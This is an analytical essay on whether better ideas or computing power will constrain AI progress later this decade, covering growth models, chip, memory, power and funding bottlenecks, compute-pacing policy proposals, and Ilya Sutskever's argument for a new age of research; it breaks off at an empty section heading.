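# Whether ideas will limit AI progress as growth in computing power slows

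## What it means for compute or ideas to limit AI progress

AI systems improve because developers train them with more computing power (*compute*) and because developers find better ideas, meaning methods and data that yield a more capable model from the same compute. Compute is counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Both compute and ideas have advanced quickly since the early 2010s, so it is hard to know what either would have achieved alone. This now matters in practice because chips, electricity or money could run short later this decade, and compute may then grow more slowly. If it does, the supply of good ideas might determine how fast AI progresses, or ideas might slow down too because researchers lack the compute to test them. AI systems have also begun to do some of the research themselves, which could make new ideas easier to find.

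"Compute" and "ideas" each cover several things, and people who disagree about the bottleneck are sometimes talking about different ones.

### Kinds of compute and kinds of ideas

*Training compute* is what a developer spends on the run that produces a finished model. Most of an AI company's research machines do something else. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, whose stock-market filings gave the research totals, the shares were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, and models that never came out. Compute spent on testing ideas, before and between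 the main runs, is *experiment compute*. (These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual arithmetic is probably somewhat smaller.)

Training and experiments compete for the same chips. Suppose a company's supply of chips stopped growing when a tenth of them went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. The company could still quadruple its training compute once by raising that share to 40%, but its experiments would lose a third of their chips, and it could not quadruple training compute again the next year.

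Compute also has a newer use in research, which is to run AI systems that write code or propose experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes this *inference compute* from training and experimental compute. Its model of automated research covers only inference compute, and Tadepalli warns that it cannot show whether a lack of the other two would prevent a runaway acceleration. Some *research labour*, the thinking and coding that go into research, now runs on chips, so it is no longer wholly separate from compute.

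"Ideas" also covers several kinds of work. Somebody has to think of an improvement, choose it over other candidates, turn it into working code, and test it. In 2022, for example, researchers found that developers had been striking the wrong balance between the size of a language model and the amount of text they trained it on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that correcting the balance cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four, called a *compute multiplier*, at the scale of the largest models of the time. The idea can be stated in a sentence, but someone also had to judge that it deserved computing power more than rival proposals did, engineers had to write the training code, and the evidence came from training and comparing models of many sizes.

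The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI research, separates coding, experiment compute and *research taste*, which is skill in setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. AI could remove one of these limits without changing the others. Automated coding gets experiments ready sooner but does not supply chips to run them, and in the model, further gains in coding matter less as experiment compute runs short. "Ideas will be scarce" could therefore mean that few people have promising ideas, that few can tell which ideas are promising, or that few ideas have passed a test. Testing ideas takes compute, so a shortage of tested ideas may really be a shortage of chips.

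### Effective compute

To compare compute with better methods, researchers measure both in one unit, *effective compute*. It equals *C* × *A*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods and data have cut the compute needed for a given performance since some starting date. A model's effective compute is therefore the compute a developer would have needed to match it using the methods of the starting date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

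Suppose *C* grows 4-fold a year and *A* 3-fold, so effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. These round numbers are close to published estimates. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a trend of 4.5-fold a year for the largest training runs. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means *A* grew a little under 3-fold a year.

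If growth in *C* slows to 1.5-fold a year while *A* keeps growing 3-fold, effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year. That is still fast, but a gain that used to take one year would take about twenty months.

Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so their contributions add only in logarithms. Algorithms supplied 44% of the growth before the slowdown (log 3 / log 12) and 73% after it (log 3 / log 4.5).

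| Growth in *C* per year | Growth in *A* per year | Growth in effective compute | Share of log growth from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 44% |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 73% |
| 4× | 10× | 40× | 62% |
| 1.5× | 10× | 15× | 85% |

The table has a lower half because the growth of *A* is the most uncertain number in the example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Public data on what models cost to train are sparse, and the statistical methods rely on doubtful assumptions, such as that all labs have equally good software at any given time. The example also makes the strong assumption that the growth of *A* doesn't depend on the growth of *C*. Some improvements save more compute the larger the training run, so slower growth in *C* could slow the growth of *A* too.

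### Why a larger share does not settle the matter

Algorithms' share of progress rose to 73% between the first two rows of the table because compute contributed less, not because anything about algorithms changed. The higher share therefore doesn't prove that ideas have become the constraint. If *C* stopped growing altogether, algorithms would account for 100% of progress, even though a shortage of chips might still be holding researchers back.

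The *binding constraint* is the input for which a given small percentage increase would speed up progress the most. If a lab would gain more from 10% more experiment compute than from 10% more research labour, experiment compute is the binding constraint, regardless of that year's growth accounting. Applying this test requires a theory of how research raises *A*.

Most economic models of AI progress borrow theirs from Charles Jones, who studies economic growth. Many earlier models implied that a larger research workforce should bring permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Its law of idea production, applied to algorithms, is:

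$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta \, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. *R* is research input, meaning everything that goes into research at a given moment, and δ is a constant for how productive that input is. The exponent λ accounts for teams repeating each other's work and getting in each other's way. At λ = 0.5, for example, four times the research input only doubles the speed. The positive exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls these the "stepping-on-toes" and "fishing-out" effects.

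Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, δ*R*^λ*A*^(−β), which falls as *A* rises unless *R* rises enough to compensate. With constant *R*, progress continues, but each doubling of *A* takes 2^β times as long as the last, which is twice as long at β = 1 and about 23% longer at β = 0.3. To hold the growth rate of *A* steady, research input has to keep growing at β/λ times that rate. If research input includes experiment compute, a slowdown in chips eventually slows the growth of *A*, unless growth in research labour makes up for it. The effect is delayed because the research input already in place continues to raise *A*.

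*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured the fishing-out effect in several industries. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace held for decades, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) converts this into a β of about 0.2. As a rough check, twenty doublings multiply chip density by about a million, and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16, which is close to 18. For the US economy as a whole, Jones gets a β of about 3, so the effect differs greatly between fields. The same mechanism plausibly applies to AI, though neither number transfers directly. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up are removing duplicate text from training data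 and rebalancing model size against data.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute how Bloom and colleagues put their finding. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they report that patents per unit of research input have been rising, while firms' growth has weakened after accounting for patenting. Bloom and colleagues conceded that a more accurate title for their own paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The distinction changes little for AI, because *A* measures gains in efficiency, not the number of ideas.

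### Combining labour and experiments

Jones's *R* lumps all research inputs together, so it cannot by itself show whether labour or compute binds. The simplest way to split it is the Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

$$R = L^{1-\gamma} K^{\gamma}$$

Here *L* is research labour, *K* is experiment compute, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats this formula as the middle case between inputs that replace each other easily and those that do so poorly. In an example from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the two inputs are code and everything else. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI multiplies the code produced by eight, with the rest of the work unchanged, research output is multiplied by the square root of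 eight, or about 2.8.

With this form, the marginal test compares exponents. One per cent more experiment compute raises *R* by γ per cent, and one per cent more labour raises it by 1 − γ per cent. (Duplication, the λ in Jones's law, shrinks both effects equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.) METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts labour's share of the total weight between 0.12 and 0.35. At 0.25, doubling research labour raises research input by 19%, while doubling experiment compute raises it by 68%. Ten times the labour would not quite double research input. On those weights, experiment compute is the binding constraint both before and after a slowdown.

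But the note describes its parameter values as educated guesses, and the same formula gives the opposite answer if labour's weight is set at 0.75. Much of the dispute over compute and ideas is about the value of this weight.

The remaining question is whether the Cobb-Douglas formula is right. Under it, neither input sets a hard limit on progress. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, and one researcher with infinite compute would make infinite progress. According to METR, a member of the AI Futures Project rejected the formula because of that second implication. METR replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question, which is too little for the choice of formula to affect the results much. Economists who want each input's influence to change as it becomes scarce use a more general function, called constant elasticity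 of substitution (CES).

### Slower growth is different from a shortage

A stock of chips that grows 4-fold a year is 64 times as large after three years, while one that grows 1.5-fold a year is 3.4 times as large. In both cases the lab has more chips every year, so it can still run any experiment it can run today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes OpenAI's commitment of about 50 billion dollars to compute in 2026 as roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI's computing power could grow far more slowly after that without ever shrinking.

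Whether compute is scarce depends on how much people want to do with it. Suppose the number of researchers, human and AI together, doubles every year while compute for experiments grows 1.5-fold. Each researcher then has a quarter less compute every year. Similarly, in the METR simulation runs where AI takes over nearly all of AI research by about 2030, each human or AI coder ends up with much less compute than today, even though total compute grows throughout. So compute for experiments could run short because research labour becomes cheap and abundant, even if the supply of chips grows as fast as before.

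### Replaceability and the three views

How much one researcher's work matters also depends on which input is scarce. The *replaceability* of a contribution is how soon others would have made it if its author had not. If a rival would have found the same method three months later, the author has given the world three extra months of using it. When ideas are plentiful and compute for experiments is scarce, several people probably have the idea already, and whoever gets the chips first gets the result, so most authors are easy to replace. If good ideas are the scarce input, extra chips do little to help others find the missing idea sooner, and it could be years before someone else does.

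People who expect compute growth to slow, or research to become automated, hold three main views about what follows. The first is that progress will depend on ideas, specifically on who finds better methods, once nobody can rely on rapidly growing training runs. The second is that algorithmic progress will slow along with compute growth, because finding improvements and getting their full benefit both take more and more compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the resulting delay. The third is that automated researchers will make ideas abundant, perhaps enough to accelerate AI progress without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) judges this acceleration plausible.

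## Whether and when growth in computing power will slow

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. It may only be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

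Chip sales that grow 2.5-fold a year still double every nine months. How much of that growth reaches AI research depends on who gets the chips and what they use them for.

### Sales, stock and training runs

The stock of working chips is the sum of past sales, minus retired chips. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while. Suppose companies buy 1 unit of compute in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth, and retire none. Sales grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold a year after that. The stock grows from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5 units, which is a 3.1-fold increase in the third year and a 2.7-fold increase in the fourth. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate continues to fall towards 2.5-fold.

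The real figures follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports only 2.6-fold growth for the latest year. If sales in the example stayed at 37.5 units, the stock would still rise by 63% in the next year, then by 39%, then by 28%. The stock can keep growing at its present rate only if sales keep rising, so a limit on chip production would slow its growth even if production never fell.

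A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's total if the company takes a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is rising about 4-fold a year at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and 3-fold at OpenAI. Compute grows faster than spending because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. But a company's share can't rise indefinitely. If a company held a tenth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled its own compute every year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would need the entire total in under five and a half years.

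The largest training runs have grown faster still, at about 5-fold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. They can grow faster than a company's total compute for a time if the company moves chips to them from experiments, since final runs used only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If research compute grew 2.2-fold a year and the final run 5-fold, the run would use 22% of research compute after one year and 50% after two. In the third year it would need more research compute than the company had. Epoch AI, which took 2.2-fold as OpenAI's growth rate in 2025, likewise expects reallocation to sustain 5-fold growth for only another year or two. Training runs are therefore a poor early warning of a slowdown in the supply of chips, because they could keep growing for a while after supply had slowed, and then slow abruptly.

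The size of individual data centres gives an earlier signal. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its mid-2026 schedule of planned sites, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 takes the record in July 2026, with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s. The next listed site to beat that is one of Google's, due to reach 2 million in October 2027, followed by Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028. On that schedule, the record would double about every ten months from mid-2026. Epoch may have missed some sites, and developers can spread a training run over several, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

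### Power

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chips arrive within months of an order, but a site can't run them until it has a grid connection or its own power plant. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build.

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency lists grid connection delays and power equipment shortages among the limits, and it doesn't expect companies to build every planned project.

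Three quarters of 500 terawatt-hours a year is about 43 gigawatts of continuous power. Added to today's tens of gigawatts, that would raise AI's power use perhaps two- or threefold. But a stock of compute that grew 2.5-fold a year for four years would become 39 times as large. With three times the power, chips would have to do 13 times as much arithmetic per watt, which is a demanding 1.9-fold improvement every year. Either the projection is too low, which is quite possible given how fast the industry has been building, or growth in compute will slow before 2030.

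### Memory, packaging and chip factories

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data. Packaging joins the two with very dense wiring. A shortage of any of these delays the finished chip.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, when four US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took nearly everything that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck. All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

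This is partly because each new chip needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as its H200. Memory made up about half of component costs at the start of 2024 and two thirds by the end of 2025.

Logic has been easier to get, because AI companies could outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. Epoch AI calculates that the four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging and memory supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Going from 12% to all of it would be an eightfold increase, and AI companies have started to use up that one-time increase. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described shortages of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in March, and by July AI chips accounted for around a third of the company's revenue, according to Morgan (2026) in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*. Once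 AI can't take much more capacity from other products, its supply can grow only as fast as chips improve and factories expand.

TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. New factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits and come largely from the Dutch company ASML. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, identifies these machines as the limit for 2028 to 2030. According to the notes, ASML makes about 70 of its most advanced machines a year and will make about 100 a year by 2030, and 3.5 machines support one gigawatt of AI chips. About 700 machines by 2030 would therefore support at most 200 gigawatts. These figures are second-hand, and many of the machines will be used for other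 products. But even a quarter of that total would exceed the extra power for AI that the International Energy Agency projects, so electricity looks like the nearer limit.

### Money

Until recently, the largest technology companies could raise spending on data centres by using more of the cash from their businesses. But in June 2026 Epoch found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. To raise spending further after that, they will have to earn more, borrow, sell shares or draw on their reserves.

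AI developers' spending has also become large. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. Its revenue has grown quickly too. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added 6 billion dollars of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and they believe it would have added more with more compute.

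Investors can't be sure that this will continue. *Ways to think about token pricing*, an essay from July 2026, attributes the surge in demand in the first half of the year almost entirely to software development. It argues that model developers may end up as low-margin suppliers of a commodity. In that case, people could use AI heavily while its developers earned too little to pay for another tripling of compute.

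### Longer projects and cautious investors

Epoch's main argument for a slowdown combines this uncertainty with construction times. Larger amounts of compute require different kinds of projects, and those projects take longer:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Close to none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
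| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch expects investors to scale up compute in stages of perhaps tenfold, and to see what each stage earns before they pay for the next. Investors are uncertain of the returns, and if they ordered a thousand times more compute at once and the returns disappointed, they would lose most of the money. They learn what a stage earns only after the data centre has opened and the new model has reached customers, so the wait before each decision grows as projects get longer.

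Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch adjusts for lead times and puts the date at about 2035.

A five-year delay is possible even though going from 15 billion dollars to a trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, because the delays accumulate. Suppose a 2.2-fold increase takes one year at the start and a year longer for each tenfold increase in the stock, with smaller increases adding proportionally less. Reaching a trillion then takes ten years instead of five, which matches Epoch's date. Under this assumption, growth would have fallen to about 1.5-fold a year by the time OpenAI owned 150 billion dollars' worth of compute. The date is sensitive to the delay assumed for each tenfold increase. Epoch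 also considers a delay of only four months plausible, and by the same arithmetic OpenAI would then reach a trillion around 2032.

Epoch itself raises several objections. With better benchmarks, investors might be able to predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one of that size normally takes one to two years.

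Events since then count mostly against the argument. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3-fold a year by late 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold that Epoch started from, and large technology companies have been committing sums comparable to their entire cash flow without waiting long for results. Epoch's essay put Hyperion's completion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch's later schedule has the site setting a world record in January 2028. Only the fifteen-month gap before the next record site fits longer lead times. Construction probably does take longer at larger scales, but investors have so far waited much less time for results than the argument assumes.

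### Export controls

US export controls have slowed compute growth for Chinese companies. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers. New controls then effectively closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 the four US chip designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Because memory was the bottleneck, the controls probably moved compute from China to the United States more than they reduced the total.

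The United States has received 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with over 3 billion dollars of smuggled chips, about what Anthropic now spends on compute in a month. Chinese developers thus already face a limit on compute that others may face later, and their results are evidence of how far ideas can make up for it.

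### Proposals to pace the frontier

In summer 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers reach a given level of AI capability.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive endorsed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI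 systems build their own successors.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) contains the proposal that would affect research compute most directly. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and moves most of the difference to serving customers. This leaves its capabilities research with less than a third of its former compute, undoing about fifteen months of growth at 2.6-fold a year. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. Under such a cap, compute for experiments could fall even while chip sales kept rising.

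It is unclear whether any cap will come into force. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to eventually try some form of pacing, but complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to carry it out.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that the amount of compute used in deep learning would soon be unable to keep growing at its previous rate, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. It thought the slowdown might already have begun, and it advised governments to invest in talented researchers because progress would have to depend more on better algorithms and hardware.

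The slowdown CSET predicted did not happen. CSET started from the fact that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, which is about 5.3-fold growth a year. Epoch estimates that compute for the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. CSET had identified real obstacles but underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus alone cost nearly 10 billion dollars.

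That record is a good reason to distrust new forecasts of the same kind. But when Anthropic's yearly compute bill was $433 million, larger companies could fund a hundredfold increase out of existing income, and they can't now fund another hundredfold increase that way from today's level of spending.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects growth in AI computing power to slow when spending can no longer keep rising at its current rate. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The system planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have roughly 160 times the computing power, which implies that the largest training systems were growing about 3.55-fold a year. Arithmetic per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the remaining growth comes from higher spending. Nesov puts the cost of the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion. On trend, its successor in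 2028 would cost $140 billion, which he considers borderline plausible, and the one in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will fund unless AI has had a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop growing, computing power will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

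His estimate for 2026 has held up well. Epoch's mid-2026 schedule showed Abilene reaching the equivalent of about a million H100s in November, close to the 1.1 million his figures imply. The forecast for after 2028 depends on the funding assumption, which is much harder to check.

One commenter on the post used chip supply to reach a milder estimate. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and computing power per unit of chip area grows 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold. The commenter argued that Nesov had overlooked chip designers' profit margins, which should shrink when investment slows. Nesov replied that eliminating the margins would be a one-time saving of at most about 60% of a system's cost, equivalent to less than three years of growth at his slower rate. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028 even if investors kept paying.

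A more recent projection is far higher. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) extends current trends and projects that the world's capacity to run a fixed AI model will grow 3.4-fold each year to 2032. It doesn't include limits on power or funding, so it is better read as a projection of unconstrained growth.

### The case against a slowdown

The best reason to expect fast growth to continue is that customers want far more AI than existing chips can deliver. The Epoch article estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about 10-fold a year at current prices. The evidence for this is rough, mainly token counts reported by Google and other providers. But rental prices also suggest strong demand. In March 2026 the cost of renting Nvidia's Hopper chips was still rising, although they were almost two generations old. Investors can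 also get some indication of returns from rising rents before the next data centre opens, which weakens the argument from lead times.

Supply is responding, too. Google gets its own AI chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, when it reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s, almost twice the capacity of Colossus 2. One quarter isn't enough to establish a trend, but this increase and Rubin could together push growth in sales back above 2.5-fold.

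Newer chips also do some kinds of work much better than their arithmetic speed alone would suggest. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent involves moving a lot of data for each step of output, so faster memory and faster links between chips help.

That figure is less reassuring for training runs and experiments, which depend more on raw arithmetic. If both rates continued, the capacity to run AI researchers would grow almost 1.8 times as fast each year as the raw compute available to test their ideas. Heavy customer demand pays for new chips, but it also leaves fewer of the existing chips free to run experiments.

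### A range for 2027 to 2030

The evidence supports a range of about 1.5- to 3.4-fold a year for the world's stock of AI compute:

| Growth per year | Growth over three years | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4× | Budgets stop growing, and compute rises mainly because chips improve |
| 2× | 8× | Revenue pays for more chips, but power and factories hold back construction |
| 2.5× | 16× | Sales keep growing as they have since 2024 |
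| 3.4× | 39× | Revenue booms, and power and memory cease to be limits |

Average growth of about 2-fold looks most likely, with faster growth at the start of the period than at the end. Memory is the main limit through 2027, and the industry has already ordered or begun to build much of the capacity that will open by then. Power and funding should limit growth more from 2028. Growth would match the top row only if AI revenue disappoints, and the bottom row only if several shortages end sooner than suppliers expect. The computing power used for the largest training runs could grow faster than these rates for a year or two.

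## The view that better ideas will decide progress once compute slows

The best-known advocate of this view is Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. He was later OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which does research without selling a product. He explained his reasoning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*.

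Sutskever describes the years from 2012 to about 2020 as an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked. An age of scaling followed, after researchers discovered that *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, improved predictably with more compute and data. Companies favored scaling because buying chips was a much safer investment than funding open-ended research. They all started doing the same thing, and he thinks there are now "more companies than ideas". But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He therefore expects a second age of research, this time with big computers.

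Sutskever thinks the most fundamental flaw in models is that they generalise much worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone grading each attempt. He believes some principle of learning explains this and says he has ideas about what it is, but he won't discuss them in public.

He accepts that compute used to limit progress. In the 1990s, researchers with good ideas could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks labs now have enough compute to test most ideas, and he points to how little compute the big breakthroughs used. He and his co-authors built AlexNet on two GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on. The 2017 experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 8 to 64 GPUs, which he compared to about two current ones.

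None of this depends on the supply of chips, whereas CSET reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by predicting a slowdown in compute. Put together, the argument for the late 2020s has four steps:

1. Compute stops separating the competitors.
2. The known recipe yields less for each extra unit of compute.
3. Companies move their effort to new methods.
4. Whoever finds the best new method leads.

### Compute leads last longer in a slowdown

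Suppose a leading lab has ten times as much compute as a rival. If compute at both labs grows 4-fold a year, the rival reaches the leader's present level in 20 months. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, that takes nearly six years. The leader stays ten times ahead in either case, so a slowdown preserves differences in compute. A slowdown does make it harder for a company to overtake others by buying chips faster than they do, so ideas become the more likely way for the order to change, but this is a weaker claim than the first step of the argument.

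Sutskever conceded that compute becomes a big differentiator when everyone works within the same paradigm. But he argued that SSI's rivals have less compute for research than their budgets suggest, because they use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending 5 to 6 billion dollars a year on experiments, while SSI had raised 3 billion in total. If SSI spent all of that on compute over three years, it would have about as much for its one approach as OpenAI had for each of five or six equal projects. So Sutskever's argument can work only if OpenAI spreads its compute that evenly instead of concentrating it on its most promising project.

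The newer labs have also been buying compute, so they evidently expect it to keep mattering. Nvidia (2026) announced in July that a partnership with SSI would expand SSI's compute tenfold. Thinking Machines, another young lab, agreed with Nvidia to deploy at least a gigawatt of the same new systems.

### What the models of 2026 did to the claim about scaling

Throughout the age of scaling, each additional unit of compute improved models less than the one before. Under the scaling laws for pre-training, cutting a model's prediction error by a given percentage takes the same multiple of compute each time, so each cut requires far more compute than the last. The second step of the argument therefore adds something new only if the next tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the previous one did.

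AI progress showed little sign of slowing in 2026. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president called a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). That is a company's claim about its own product, but outside measurements also show rapid gains. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. No publicly available closed model had reached 323 on it before early June, but by December 3 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368. OpenAI's pre-training results also improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years.

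So the recipe, with the improvements labs keep making to it, was not exhausted in 2025. Three days after the interview, Sutskever rejected the interpretation that it was. He wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported.

This narrower claim is harder to test because Sutskever thinks companies train their models with benchmarks in mind, so he can accept rising scores and still say the models generalise badly. A better test would be to count how many examples a new model needs to learn an unfamiliar skill. He expects building a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years, so even if he is right, it might not matter much before 2030.

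We also can't tell how much of the 2026 gains came from scale, because labs change their methods with each generation. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, said in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that progress had not hit any limits and that top researchers constantly describe easy improvements still to make. If they are right, small ideas are plentiful, and the shortage Sutskever describes applies only to big ones.

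### New methods and how long a lead lasts

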